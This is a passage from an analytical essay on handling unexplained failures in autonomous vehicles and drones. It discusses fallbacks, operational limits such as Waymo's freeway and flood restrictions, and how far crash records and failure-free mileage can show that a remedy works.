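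Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for stopping in traffic and blocking streets. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that this may be why the company had the car pull over so quickly, though the published investigation doesn't give this reason. Leaving the lane is often safer, but here staying put would have been far better. Choosing correctly depended on identifying what had just happened, which the car failed to do.

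A cruder fallback did help. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin. The software detected that the car was not moving as it should, entered a degraded mode and slowed the car to a stop, without ever identifying what was wrong. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, and that it not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it.

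### A second's delay before braking

Waiting can also be the wrong choice. On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

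With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that she was in the car's path and that avoiding her would take harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the car to hold back braking for one second in such an emergency so that the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The car did not warn the operator when that second began. When it ended, a collision was still unavoidable within the braking limit. Uber had not designed the car to brake as hard as possible merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert, planned only a gentle slowdown, and hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

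A rough calculation indicates how much the delay and the limit added to the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres away when the one-second delay began, and investigators put its average braking ability on that road at 0.92 g, or 9 metres per second squared. If it had started braking that hard a fifth of a second into the delay, it would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because a false alarm could cause a needless and violent manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. (The NTSB does not say how many involved needless braking.) But the delay also applied to genuine alarms. It reduced the harm from false alarms, *bh* in the formula, by lowering *f* in the emergencies where braking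 mattered most.

Volvo had also fitted the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this off while its own system was driving, so the operator was the main fallback. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The report also cites Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to do enough about operator complacency. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people monitoring for a failure that rarely happens are likely to stop paying attention.

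After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

### When every car needs help at once

A fallback that works well for one car may work badly when hundreds use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm what to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

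ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once, although some accounts give 1,600 as the number of cars. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. Crews had to move more than 60 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the hotline Waymo provides for such calls.

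By March 2026, KQED reported, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That could be plenty on one day and far too few on another, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that all 70 operators are on duty, each request takes half a minute, and a car normally sends one an hour. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 operators busy. If 800 of the cars are caught in a blackout and each needs help after every three minutes of driving, demand exceeds the 140 requests a minute that the operators can handle, and each car waits about four and a half minutes for an answer.

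This is another common-cause failure, since one power cut made hundreds of cars need help from the same small group of people. Both *f* and *h* therefore depend on what other cars are doing. The fallback is less likely to succeed when many other cars need it too, and a needless stop does more harm when the street is already full of stationary cars. A maker would not have found either effect by testing one car at a time.

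The helpers might also have been unreachable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, and that hundreds of immobile cars could block roads during an earthquake or a fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed helpers and blocked roads together.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively". This probably reduces requests, and it relies more on the driving software. If the software is nearly always right at these junctions, the trade-off is good. But if nobody could explain a failure, the maker would be removing a check without knowing how often it was needed.

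The problem of many cars stopping together continued. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for big events and emergencies. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November when cars got stuck on flooded streets.

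### A wrong answer from a helper

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo's school bus recall, the fallback in one of the company's cars promptly reached a helper, who gave the wrong answer. The car, with nobody inside, was driving towards a school bus that had stopped in Austin to pick up children. The NTSB found that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Several human drivers went past the bus. The car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the agent answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

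The car was already in the right place, and the agent's answer let it drive on. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. Even an agent who is right 99 times in 100 would send ten cars past a loading bus for every thousand such questions. The agent's mistakes may also coincide with the software's, because cars ask about confusing scenes, and an agent who sees only the car's camera images may be confused by them too.

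Waymo could program its cars to stay put until they had also detected that the stop arms had folded away. That would guard against a wrong "No", but some cars would then wait behind a bus that had broken down with its arms out. In a later article, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggested that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars as an interim measure. A driver in the car can see the whole scene and needs no phone network, but the Uber operator had those advantages too and did not prevent the crash.

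People seem to do better when they know which symptom to look for and what to do about it, as the crew of the second Qantas A330 did. Airbus could give crews that instruction because it understood how the false data had caused the first dive.

### Where fallbacks work

Auto GCAS is a clear example of a fallback that saved a life. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

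The system needed the aircraft's position and motion, a map of the terrain and one manoeuvre that nearly always leads somewhere safe. It didn't have to detect that the pilot was unconscious. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, so the designers aimed to have it act only in the last second and a half before recovery became impossible. That is a good design above a desert, where the ground stays still and the sky is usually empty, but a car has to allow for people who may step out and for traffic behind it.

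Prompt braking can still make a collision much less severe. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). That removes about seven eighths of its kinetic energy. However, the ordinary driving software detected the girl and braked, so the case supports quick braking but does not show that a backup would work when that software fails.

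A fallback handles an unexplained failure well if something the failure has not affected can detect it, there is time to act, and a safe state is within reach. A planning program that freezes, or suddenly commands a sharp turn on an empty road, meets these conditions. So does the spinning wheel on the Cruise taxi, although the fallback in that case came too late to prevent serious injury. Fallbacks are much weaker against an error in perceiving the scene, because the same error may prevent the alarm or lead to the wrong manoeuvre. They are also weak against a failure that affects many cars at once.

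In Waymo's closed-lane failure, the fallback may create new hazards or not start. If a car recognises the cones late but still has room, it can slow down and stop. Inside the closed lane it would be out of the traffic but might block a works vehicle, and if it stopped between two cones its rear might stick out into a freeway lane. If it never recognises the closure, the fallback does not begin unless another check detects a person or a truck ahead. Because a closure stays in place for hours, several cars may reach it in turn and stop there.

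## Restricting where and when the system operates

A car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so it needs neither a monitor nor a fallback for that failure. There are two kinds of operational limits, and they require very different amounts of knowledge.

### Conditions and exposure

A limit by condition keeps the system away only from the circumstances that trigger the failure, such as floods. To set one, the maker must know the trigger, or at least a sign that reliably comes with it. A limit by exposure reduces how much or how fast the system operates, whatever the trigger is. The maker might run fewer cars, lower their speed or keep them off a whole class of road. For example, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school hours.

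The knowledge that a limit by condition needs can be written as two numbers. Let *p* be the share of failures that happen in the excluded condition, and *s* the share of those occasions on which the sign appears in time to keep the car away. The failure rate λ then falls to

λ′ = λ(1 − ps)

If the rate starts at two failures per million miles, as in the earlier worked example, and *p* and *s* are both 0.9, it drops to 0.38. If the sign appears in time only half the time, the rate drops to 1.1. If the engineers have the trigger wrong, the limit may do nothing. Suppose low sun triggers the failure, but the company blames darkness and takes its cars off freeways at night. Then *p* is zero, and customers who travel at dusk instead will add to the failures.

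A limit on total mileage reduces the number of harmful events even when nobody knows their cause. The mitigated car in the worked example caused 0.049 harmful events per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would cause about five a year, and a fleet driving 10 million would cause about one every two years. But the rate per mile stays the same, so a passenger is no safer on any given trip.

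At lower speeds, the fallback succeeds more often, and the failures it doesn't catch do less harm. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour stops in about 16 metres, compared with 85 metres at 65 miles per hour, and has about a seventh of the kinetic energy.

Keeping cars off freeways works mostly by limiting exposure, but it assumes that the failure occurs only on freeways. Waymo's filings describe the defect as occurring in freeway construction zones, but city streets have construction zones too. If the software has trouble recognising construction zones in general, some of the problem will remain on city streets after a freeway ban, though at lower speeds.

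### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Quartz (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. The car detected possibly impassable water and slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which Waymo reported the problem, says that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. The form describes this failure mode, but its field for the cause is blank, as it is in Waymo's school bus and freeway filings.

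Waymo responded by barring its cars from more of the times and places where a fast road was likely to flood. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, and all 3,791 affected vehicles had the new limits by the end of the same day. A great advantage of operational limits is that they can be imposed quickly. After the freeway incidents in May, by contrast, Waymo needed about six weeks to get new software into every driverless car.

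Waymo called the flood limits an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA acknowledged the interim measure but marked the remedy as "not supplied" and told the company to file an amended report describing it.

The trigger is known for floods, so a limit by condition should suit them, but it has to keep the car away before it reaches the water. It therefore depends on forecasts, rainfall and knowledge of which roads tend to flood. In May a Waymo car entered a flooded street in Atlanta before there had been any official warning. Waymo then suspended service in several cities, replacing a limit by condition with a much blunter limit by exposure, because streets could flood before a warning came.

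A broader sign of flooding would catch more floods, but the cars would lose more hours of service. As an invented example, suppose that some of a city's roads flood for ten hours a year. Official warnings cover 60 hours, including eight of the ten, while heavy rain falls for 300 hours and includes nine. Stopping the cars during warnings loses 60 hours of service and leaves two hours in which a car could meet a flood. Stopping them in all heavy rain loses 300 hours and still leaves one, perhaps because a water main burst on a dry day. A company that doesn't trust its sign will always have to choose between losing more service and leaving more flooded hours uncovered.

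In San Antonio, the car's own detection of the water was the best warning. If the car had stopped when it detected the water, Waymo would hardly have needed the weather limits, which substituted for a fallback that did not work. The limits may also have been too narrow, because they applied to faster roads. The recall may not have covered some of the flooded San Francisco streets where Waymo's cars got stuck in November.

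Public officials can also decide which areas are off limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that allow emergency officials to close an area to driverless cars for as long as an incident lasts. Cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended. The company then doesn't have to guess where a fire or flood is. However, officials can close an area only once they know about the emergency, and by then it may have blocked the streets the cars need to get out.

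### Three freeway restrictions in one year

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. It first restricted them after the six closed-lane events in Phoenix in April 2026. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing those events on April 20. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the restriction applied only to Phoenix, although the filing does not specify an area.

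If the report is right, Waymo applied the restriction to the area where its cars had failed. That makes sense if something about Phoenix triggered the failures, such as the design of its ramp signs, but there is no evidence that Waymo had established this. Four weeks later, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The condition for lifting the April restriction was also weak. The restriction was to last until Waymo had put operational mitigations in place, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". A company can meet such a condition without showing that the mitigations have had any effect.

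The 19 May restriction, imposed after the Bay Area incidents, covered all freeways and was to last until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. The company's Safety Board met on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars behaved near construction zones. On 8 June it decided on a recall. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

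It is unclear whether Waymo had found the root causes by then. It filed one version of its report in mid-June, before describing the remedy in any detail, and an amended version on 2 July. NHTSA published both. They describe the defect in the same words, with "and/or" between the two explanations, and both leave the field for the cause empty. The remedy included measures to address each explanation. Waymo may have confirmed both explanations, or it may have designed against every cause it could think of, as Boeing did with the 787 battery.

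The remedy also added a limit based on operating conditions. Waymo changed its operations to identify possible entries into "pre-planned construction zones" more reliably. This can work well for roadworks that a highway agency has announced, but it helps little when a crew closes a lane at short notice after a crash.

The next incidents that Waymo reported began on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. Fourteen quiet weeks may sound encouraging, but the original software had been in freeway service for about five months before the first event with a date in the filings. (The May decision also took account of "other events", which Waymo did not describe.)

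Three of the eight incidents up to 6 November probably involved the cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) takes that date from the DMV's account. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests another attempt to keep cars away from closures. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

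The California ban followed on 11 November, then Waymo's own suspension in its other markets and, on 19 November, the second closed-lane recall.

| Restriction | Where it applied | Condition for lifting it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, by Waymo | Reportedly Phoenix only | Operational mitigations in place | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| 19 May 2026, by Waymo | All freeways | Root causes identified and addressed | Service resumed on 25 June; 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
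| 11 November 2026, by the DMV | California freeways; Waymo stopped elsewhere too | Evidence that the cars respond safely to construction zones and other hazards | Final remedy still in development |

Claims Journal noted that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported none in the 13 spring incidents. This is only partly reassuring. If one entry in ten injured someone, there would still be an 8 per cent chance of no injuries in 24 entries, and a higher chance if cars that entered together faced similar conditions.

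### Whether the autumn incidents had the same causes

The DMV treated the autumn incidents as a recurrence. The cars did repeat the earlier behavior, but the filings do not establish that the cause was the same.

Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. (He attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to Waymo's federal filing.) Waymo had given two explanations in the spring, failure to recognise the construction zone and a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards. The autumn description includes the first but doesn't explicitly mention the second, although "failing to avoid" is vague enough to include it. Waymo also told reporters that the incidents arose in "unusual circumstances", which doesn't identify a cause.

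The most likely link between the two sets of incidents is therefore difficulty recognising closures, which the June software was supposed to reduce. The software may have improved recognition of only the kinds of closure the cars had met in the spring. A later software change may also have undone some of the improvement.

The cars had also changed. The first recall covered only fifth-generation cars, because no others could drive on freeways without a person inside, but Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations. The two generations have different sensors. If Waymo found the same error in both, it would have reason to suspect the software or training data they share. If nearly all the autumn incidents involved sixth-generation cars, the June remedy might have worked on the cars it was designed for. A count of the incidents by generation would help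 distinguish these possibilities.

The November restriction was equally effective under all of these explanations, because a car kept off the freeway cannot enter closed freeway lanes. The ban also covers failures unrelated to cones. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A restriction that applied only to construction zones would not have prevented this.

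### What a freeway ban costs

The most obvious drawback is slower trips. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. (Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas, with the same five on freeways.) Service on surface streets continued in all of them. The delay is small for a short trip across town, but a customer going from San Francisco to San Jose may stop using Waymo altogether.

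Banning the cars from freeways moves trips onto surface streets, which may be more dangerous. Suppose that the cars have 0.5 harmful events per million freeway miles for ordinary reasons and another 0.2 because they enter closed lanes, but 1.0 per million miles on surface streets. Moving a million miles from freeways to surface streets would then prevent 0.7 harmful events and cause 1.0. These figures are invented too, but freeways are generally the safest roads per mile for human drivers, because they have no junctions and few pedestrians. The ban also changes who is at risk, since it protects road crews but sends more cars past people on foot.

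Some customers will take a car with a human driver instead. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the same were true on freeways, every trip the ban shifted to a human driver would add some risk. But Waymo's public freeway service was only a year old when it stopped, so most of the miles behind that figure were presumably on surface streets. That makes it weak evidence about freeways.

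I would be wrong to conclude from this that the ban was a mistake.

### How drone regulators weigh exposure against evidence

Aviation authorities have turned the trade between exposure and knowledge into a formal method for drones. It is called SORA, short for Specific Operations Risk Assessment, and it comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. SORA is meant for flights that are too risky for the general rules but do not justify certifying the drone as one would an airliner. Under version 2.5, published in 2024, an operator works through roughly these steps:

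1. The operator finds the ground risk class, a number that rises with the drone's size and speed and with the density of people below.
2. Measures that protect people on the ground, such as a parachute, can lower the class.
3. The operator assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft.
4. The two risks together give an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must produce.
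5. The operator shows that the drone will stay inside the planned area. The demands are stricter if there are many more people next to it.

For a drone up to three metres across that flies at up to 35 metres per second, with almost no chance of meeting other aircraft and no protective measures, the results are as follows:

| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
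| Nobody except those involved in the flight | 1 | I |
| Fewer than 5 | 3 | II |
| Fewer than 50 | 4 | III |
| Fewer than 500 | 5 | IV |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 6 | V |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 7 | VI |

SORA requires the operator to show that the drone meets an airworthiness design standard only from level IV upward. The requirement becomes stricter at higher levels, and at level VI an outside body has to check the evidence. A farmer surveying empty fields at level I or II can therefore use a drone that occasionally crashes for unknown reasons, but could not fly the same drone over a city.

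The reasoning is that expected harm is proportional to how often the drone falls multiplied by how many people are underneath. A drone that falls once in 100 hours over five people per square kilometre hits someone about as often as one that falls once in 10,000 hours over 500. This applies premise 1 of the argument for substitution, that only expected harm counts. But each person in the sparsely populated area faces a hundred times the risk, per hour of flight overhead, of each person in the densely populated one.

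Flying a drone over sparsely populated fields limits the harm from a failure only if the drone cannot drift into the next town. An operator can contain it by fitting a separate device that cuts the motors when the drone crosses a boundary. The device must track the drone's position, but it works even if nobody knows why the drone strayed.

This approach suits driverless taxis poorly because they are useful only where there are people. A company could reduce exposure by running them when roads are quiet, but road crews often close lanes at night because traffic is light then, so the limit might reduce exposure for other drivers while increasing it for the workers. Exposure therefore has to be judged by how many people the particular failure could endanger.

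### Lifting a limit

A freeway ban can guarantee that cars will not enter closed freeway lanes if something reliable enforces it. In a taxi fleet, the route planner can enforce the ban using a map that marks the freeways. The planner doesn't need to interpret cones, so an error that makes a car misjudge a closure is unlikely to also send it up a freeway ramp. The ban therefore supports premise 2, that a maker can cut harm without knowing the cause, more strongly than any monitor does. A weather limit guarantees less because it depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

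The guarantee ends when the company lifts the limit. Cars that stay off freeways get no better at driving on them and produce no new failures there for engineers to study. According to Potter, Waymo has partly avoided this problem by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. But if a specialist takes over as the cones come into view, the engineers can't see directly what the car would have done.

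What Waymo must know before lifting a limit depends on whether it can reproduce the conditions that trigger the failure. It could flood a test road to various depths and drive cars at the water hundreds of times, at different speeds and in different light. If the cars stopped every time, Waymo would have good grounds for relaxing the flood limits, even if nobody had explained why the old software drove on. It would still have to make sure the test floods looked like real ones.

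Closed lanes are harder to test. They are easy to stage, but the cars presumably handle most of them correctly, and nobody outside the company knows what distinguishes the ones they enter. A hundred successful tests with ordinary closures would therefore prove little. Engineers could replay the 24 recorded incidents with the new software, and a car that still entered the lane would clearly not be ready. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the engineers had probably used the same recordings to develop the fix. Without knowing what triggers the failure, Waymo would need either to confirm a cause by experiment or to record enough freeway driving to show that the failures had become rare, which could take a great many miles.

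According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV requires Waymo to provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It has not asked Waymo to identify what caused the failures. This condition is better than the one Waymo set in April because it concerns what the cars do rather than what the company has installed. But choosing the right construction zones for the demonstration requires some knowledge of what triggers the failures.

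Waymo could also return to freeways in stages, starting with a few cars in one city. A small fleet would do less harm if the remedy failed, though it would take longer to reveal the failure. The company could decide in advance what would make it suspend freeway driving again, such as a single entry into a closed lane. In the autumn, its cars had entered closed lanes at least eight times before the three incidents of 9 November, yet they were still using freeways.

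## What operating experience can prove about an unexplained failure

A company that wants to lift a restriction can cite its cars' driving record. Suppose that a fleet has covered hundreds of millions of miles and hurt far fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. The injury count includes harm from every cause, explained or not, and from the mitigations themselves, such as a collision after a needless stop. The company doesn't have to estimate the coverage of its monitors or the success rate of its fallbacks, because it has measured the harm that remains with both in use. This is the best statistical support for premise 3, that a maker can demonstrate a cut in harm without knowing the cause of a failure.

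### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
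| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals here use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, and treat the human rate as exact.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It doesn't correct the other two rows for underreporting, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only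 crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, uses much the same method for the first 56.7 million miles.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, checked the result differently in *Rise of the machines*. They read the narrative of each reported crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven little.

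*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Because it does not use mileage, it cannot give a crash rate, but its results agree in direction with Waymo's.

How much safer Waymo appears than human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27. They covered a wider urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, and these differences explain at least part of the gap. Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67, which is 47 per cent below even the lower benchmark. That comparison is unfavourable to Waymo, because its figure includes every alleged injury and the human one includes only those the police recorded.

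Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82 per cent.

The average human driver is a benchmark that includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues think it is useful but point out that beating it does not make a car safe. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes they studied happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so the choice of roads may account for some of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. They also warn that the results may not carry over to new cities.

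None of these objections comes close to explaining the whole reduction. Waymo's fleet very probably injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets.

### Harm outside the count

The record also limits how much harm an unexplained failure could have caused. The upper end of the interval for three serious crashes is about 8.8 crashes, or one every 31 million miles. A single failure mode cannot have caused more crashes than all failure modes combined, so none is likely to have caused serious injuries more often than that on those streets.

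This limit does not apply to the closed-lane failure, because the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles. Analysts have made a similar criticism, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The table also leaves out some harm on city streets. Waymo counts a crash only if another vehicle, person or object touched its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a Waymo car brakes for no reason and two other vehicles collide behind it without touching it, the table omits that crash. It also omits the delay that stalled Waymo cars caused an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

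The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. If, besides the three crashes in the table, Waymo's cars had seriously injured five road workers, the reduction would still be 86 per cent. A disaster can also be too rare to have happened yet. A failure that kills ten people and occurs on average once in a billion miles would have a 76 per cent chance of not appearing in 271 million miles.

Finally, crash totals include a failure only if it causes a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses, so the crash table would look the same whether or not the company had fixed that behaviour. To find out whether a remedy works, engineers have to count the failures, including those that don't cause a crash.

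### Testing a remedy by waiting

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving *N* miles without one is

P(no failure in N miles) = e^(−λN)

When λN = 3, this comes to about 5 per cent. So after *N* miles without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is

λ ≤ 3/N

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. (The exact figure is 2.996.) The earlier bound on a monitor's coverage applies the same idea to known failures instead of miles.

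Suppose a failure used to occur once in 5 million miles, and the company installs a remedy without knowing the cause. After 15 million miles without a recurrence, the company can conclude with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the rate has fallen. To show with the same confidence that it has fallen at least tenfold, to no more than one in 50 million miles, the company needs 150 million miles without a recurrence.

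Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March. The total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June, so the fleet was driving roughly 4 million miles a week. The last column of the next table applies to a failure that can happen only on roads that make up a tenth of the fleet's mileage. That share is hypothetical, but it might be about right for freeways.

| What the company wants to show | Miles without a failure | Weeks, if every mile counts | Weeks, if a tenth of miles count |
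|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has dropped | 15 million | 4 | 38 |
| It has halved | 30 million | 8 | 75 |
| It has dropped tenfold | 150 million | 38 | 375 |

Four weeks is quick, but 375 weeks is more than seven years. Waymo's freeway remedy of June 2026 had been back in service for 14 weeks when the next reported closed-lane incidents began.

A good remedy can also fail this test. Even if it has cut the true failure rate twentyfold, there is still a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 150 million miles. To be fairly sure of proving a tenfold cut in that distance, a company needs a remedy that cuts the rate closer to a hundredfold. A remedy may still be useful after one recurrence, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so the company needs about 237 million miles instead of 150 million to prove the same tenfold cut.

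The old rate is uncertain as well. "Once in 5 million miles" might mean three failures in 15 million miles. If the next 15 million miles bring none, chance could still be the explanation. If the remedy had changed nothing, each of the three failures would have been equally likely to fall in either half of the 30 million miles, so all three would fall in the first half one time in eight. To get that chance down to 5 per cent, the company needs about 26 million miles without a failure after the remedy. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad run, when the rate looks higher than it is, so some improvement would follow even if they did nothing.

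All of this assumes the company notices every failure. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves without touching anything may go unnoticed. If people notice only one failure in five, 15 million miles without a *reported* failure provide only as much evidence as 3 million miles in which every failure would be noticed. NHTSA reasoned this way in October 2025, when it opened its school bus investigation based on a single incident in a news report. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about 2 million a week, and the agency concluded, partly from the mileage, that other such incidents had probably already happened.

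Operating records also need enough detail to distinguish between types of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. Its log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions without showing how many were false alarms and how many were missed dangers. The paper finds that assessors who work from such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use it cautiously.

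When a monitor intervenes, engineers have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, and the result depends on their model of how other drivers would have reacted.

### Deciding what to count

A failure depends on its trigger, although miles are a convenient unit for measuring operating experience. For example, the seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May 2026 may count as only one failure.

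Clustering weakens evidence of success in the same way. Suppose that 50 cars pass each of 200 lane closures and none enters a closed lane. If all 10,000 passes were independent, the bound would be 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent of passes. But if the layout of the cones determines whether cars are misled, so that each closure misleads either every car or none, the fleet has completed only 200 independent trials. The bound is then 3/200, so up to 1.5 per cent of closures could still mislead every car that passes them.

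The right calculation depends on what triggers the failure. If the trigger is the layout of the cones, the company should count closures. If a passing lorry has to hide a cone at the wrong moment, conditions differ each time a car passes, so counting passes is more accurate. A company that doesn't know the trigger can use the more cautious count, but it may not know which count that is. For example, two hundred closures that one contractor laid out in the same way may provide little more evidence than one closure.

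Seasonal changes cause a similar problem. During a ten-week school holiday, Waymo's fleet drives about 40 million miles, nearly three times the distance needed in the example above to rule out that nothing has changed. But the cars encounter hardly any stopped school buses during the holiday, so those miles are almost no evidence of how they behave near one. This is obvious because we know that the failure involves school buses. When the trigger is unknown, it is easy to count irrelevant miles as evidence without noticing the mistake.

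Suppose a failure occurs only when the sun is low and the road is wet, and that this combination is ten times as common in winter as in summer. If the failure occurs once in 5 million miles in winter, it occurs once in 50 million in summer. A company that installs a useless remedy in spring then has a 74 per cent chance of driving 15 million summer miles without a recurrence. If that happens, its engineers would believe until winter that they had fixed the problem.

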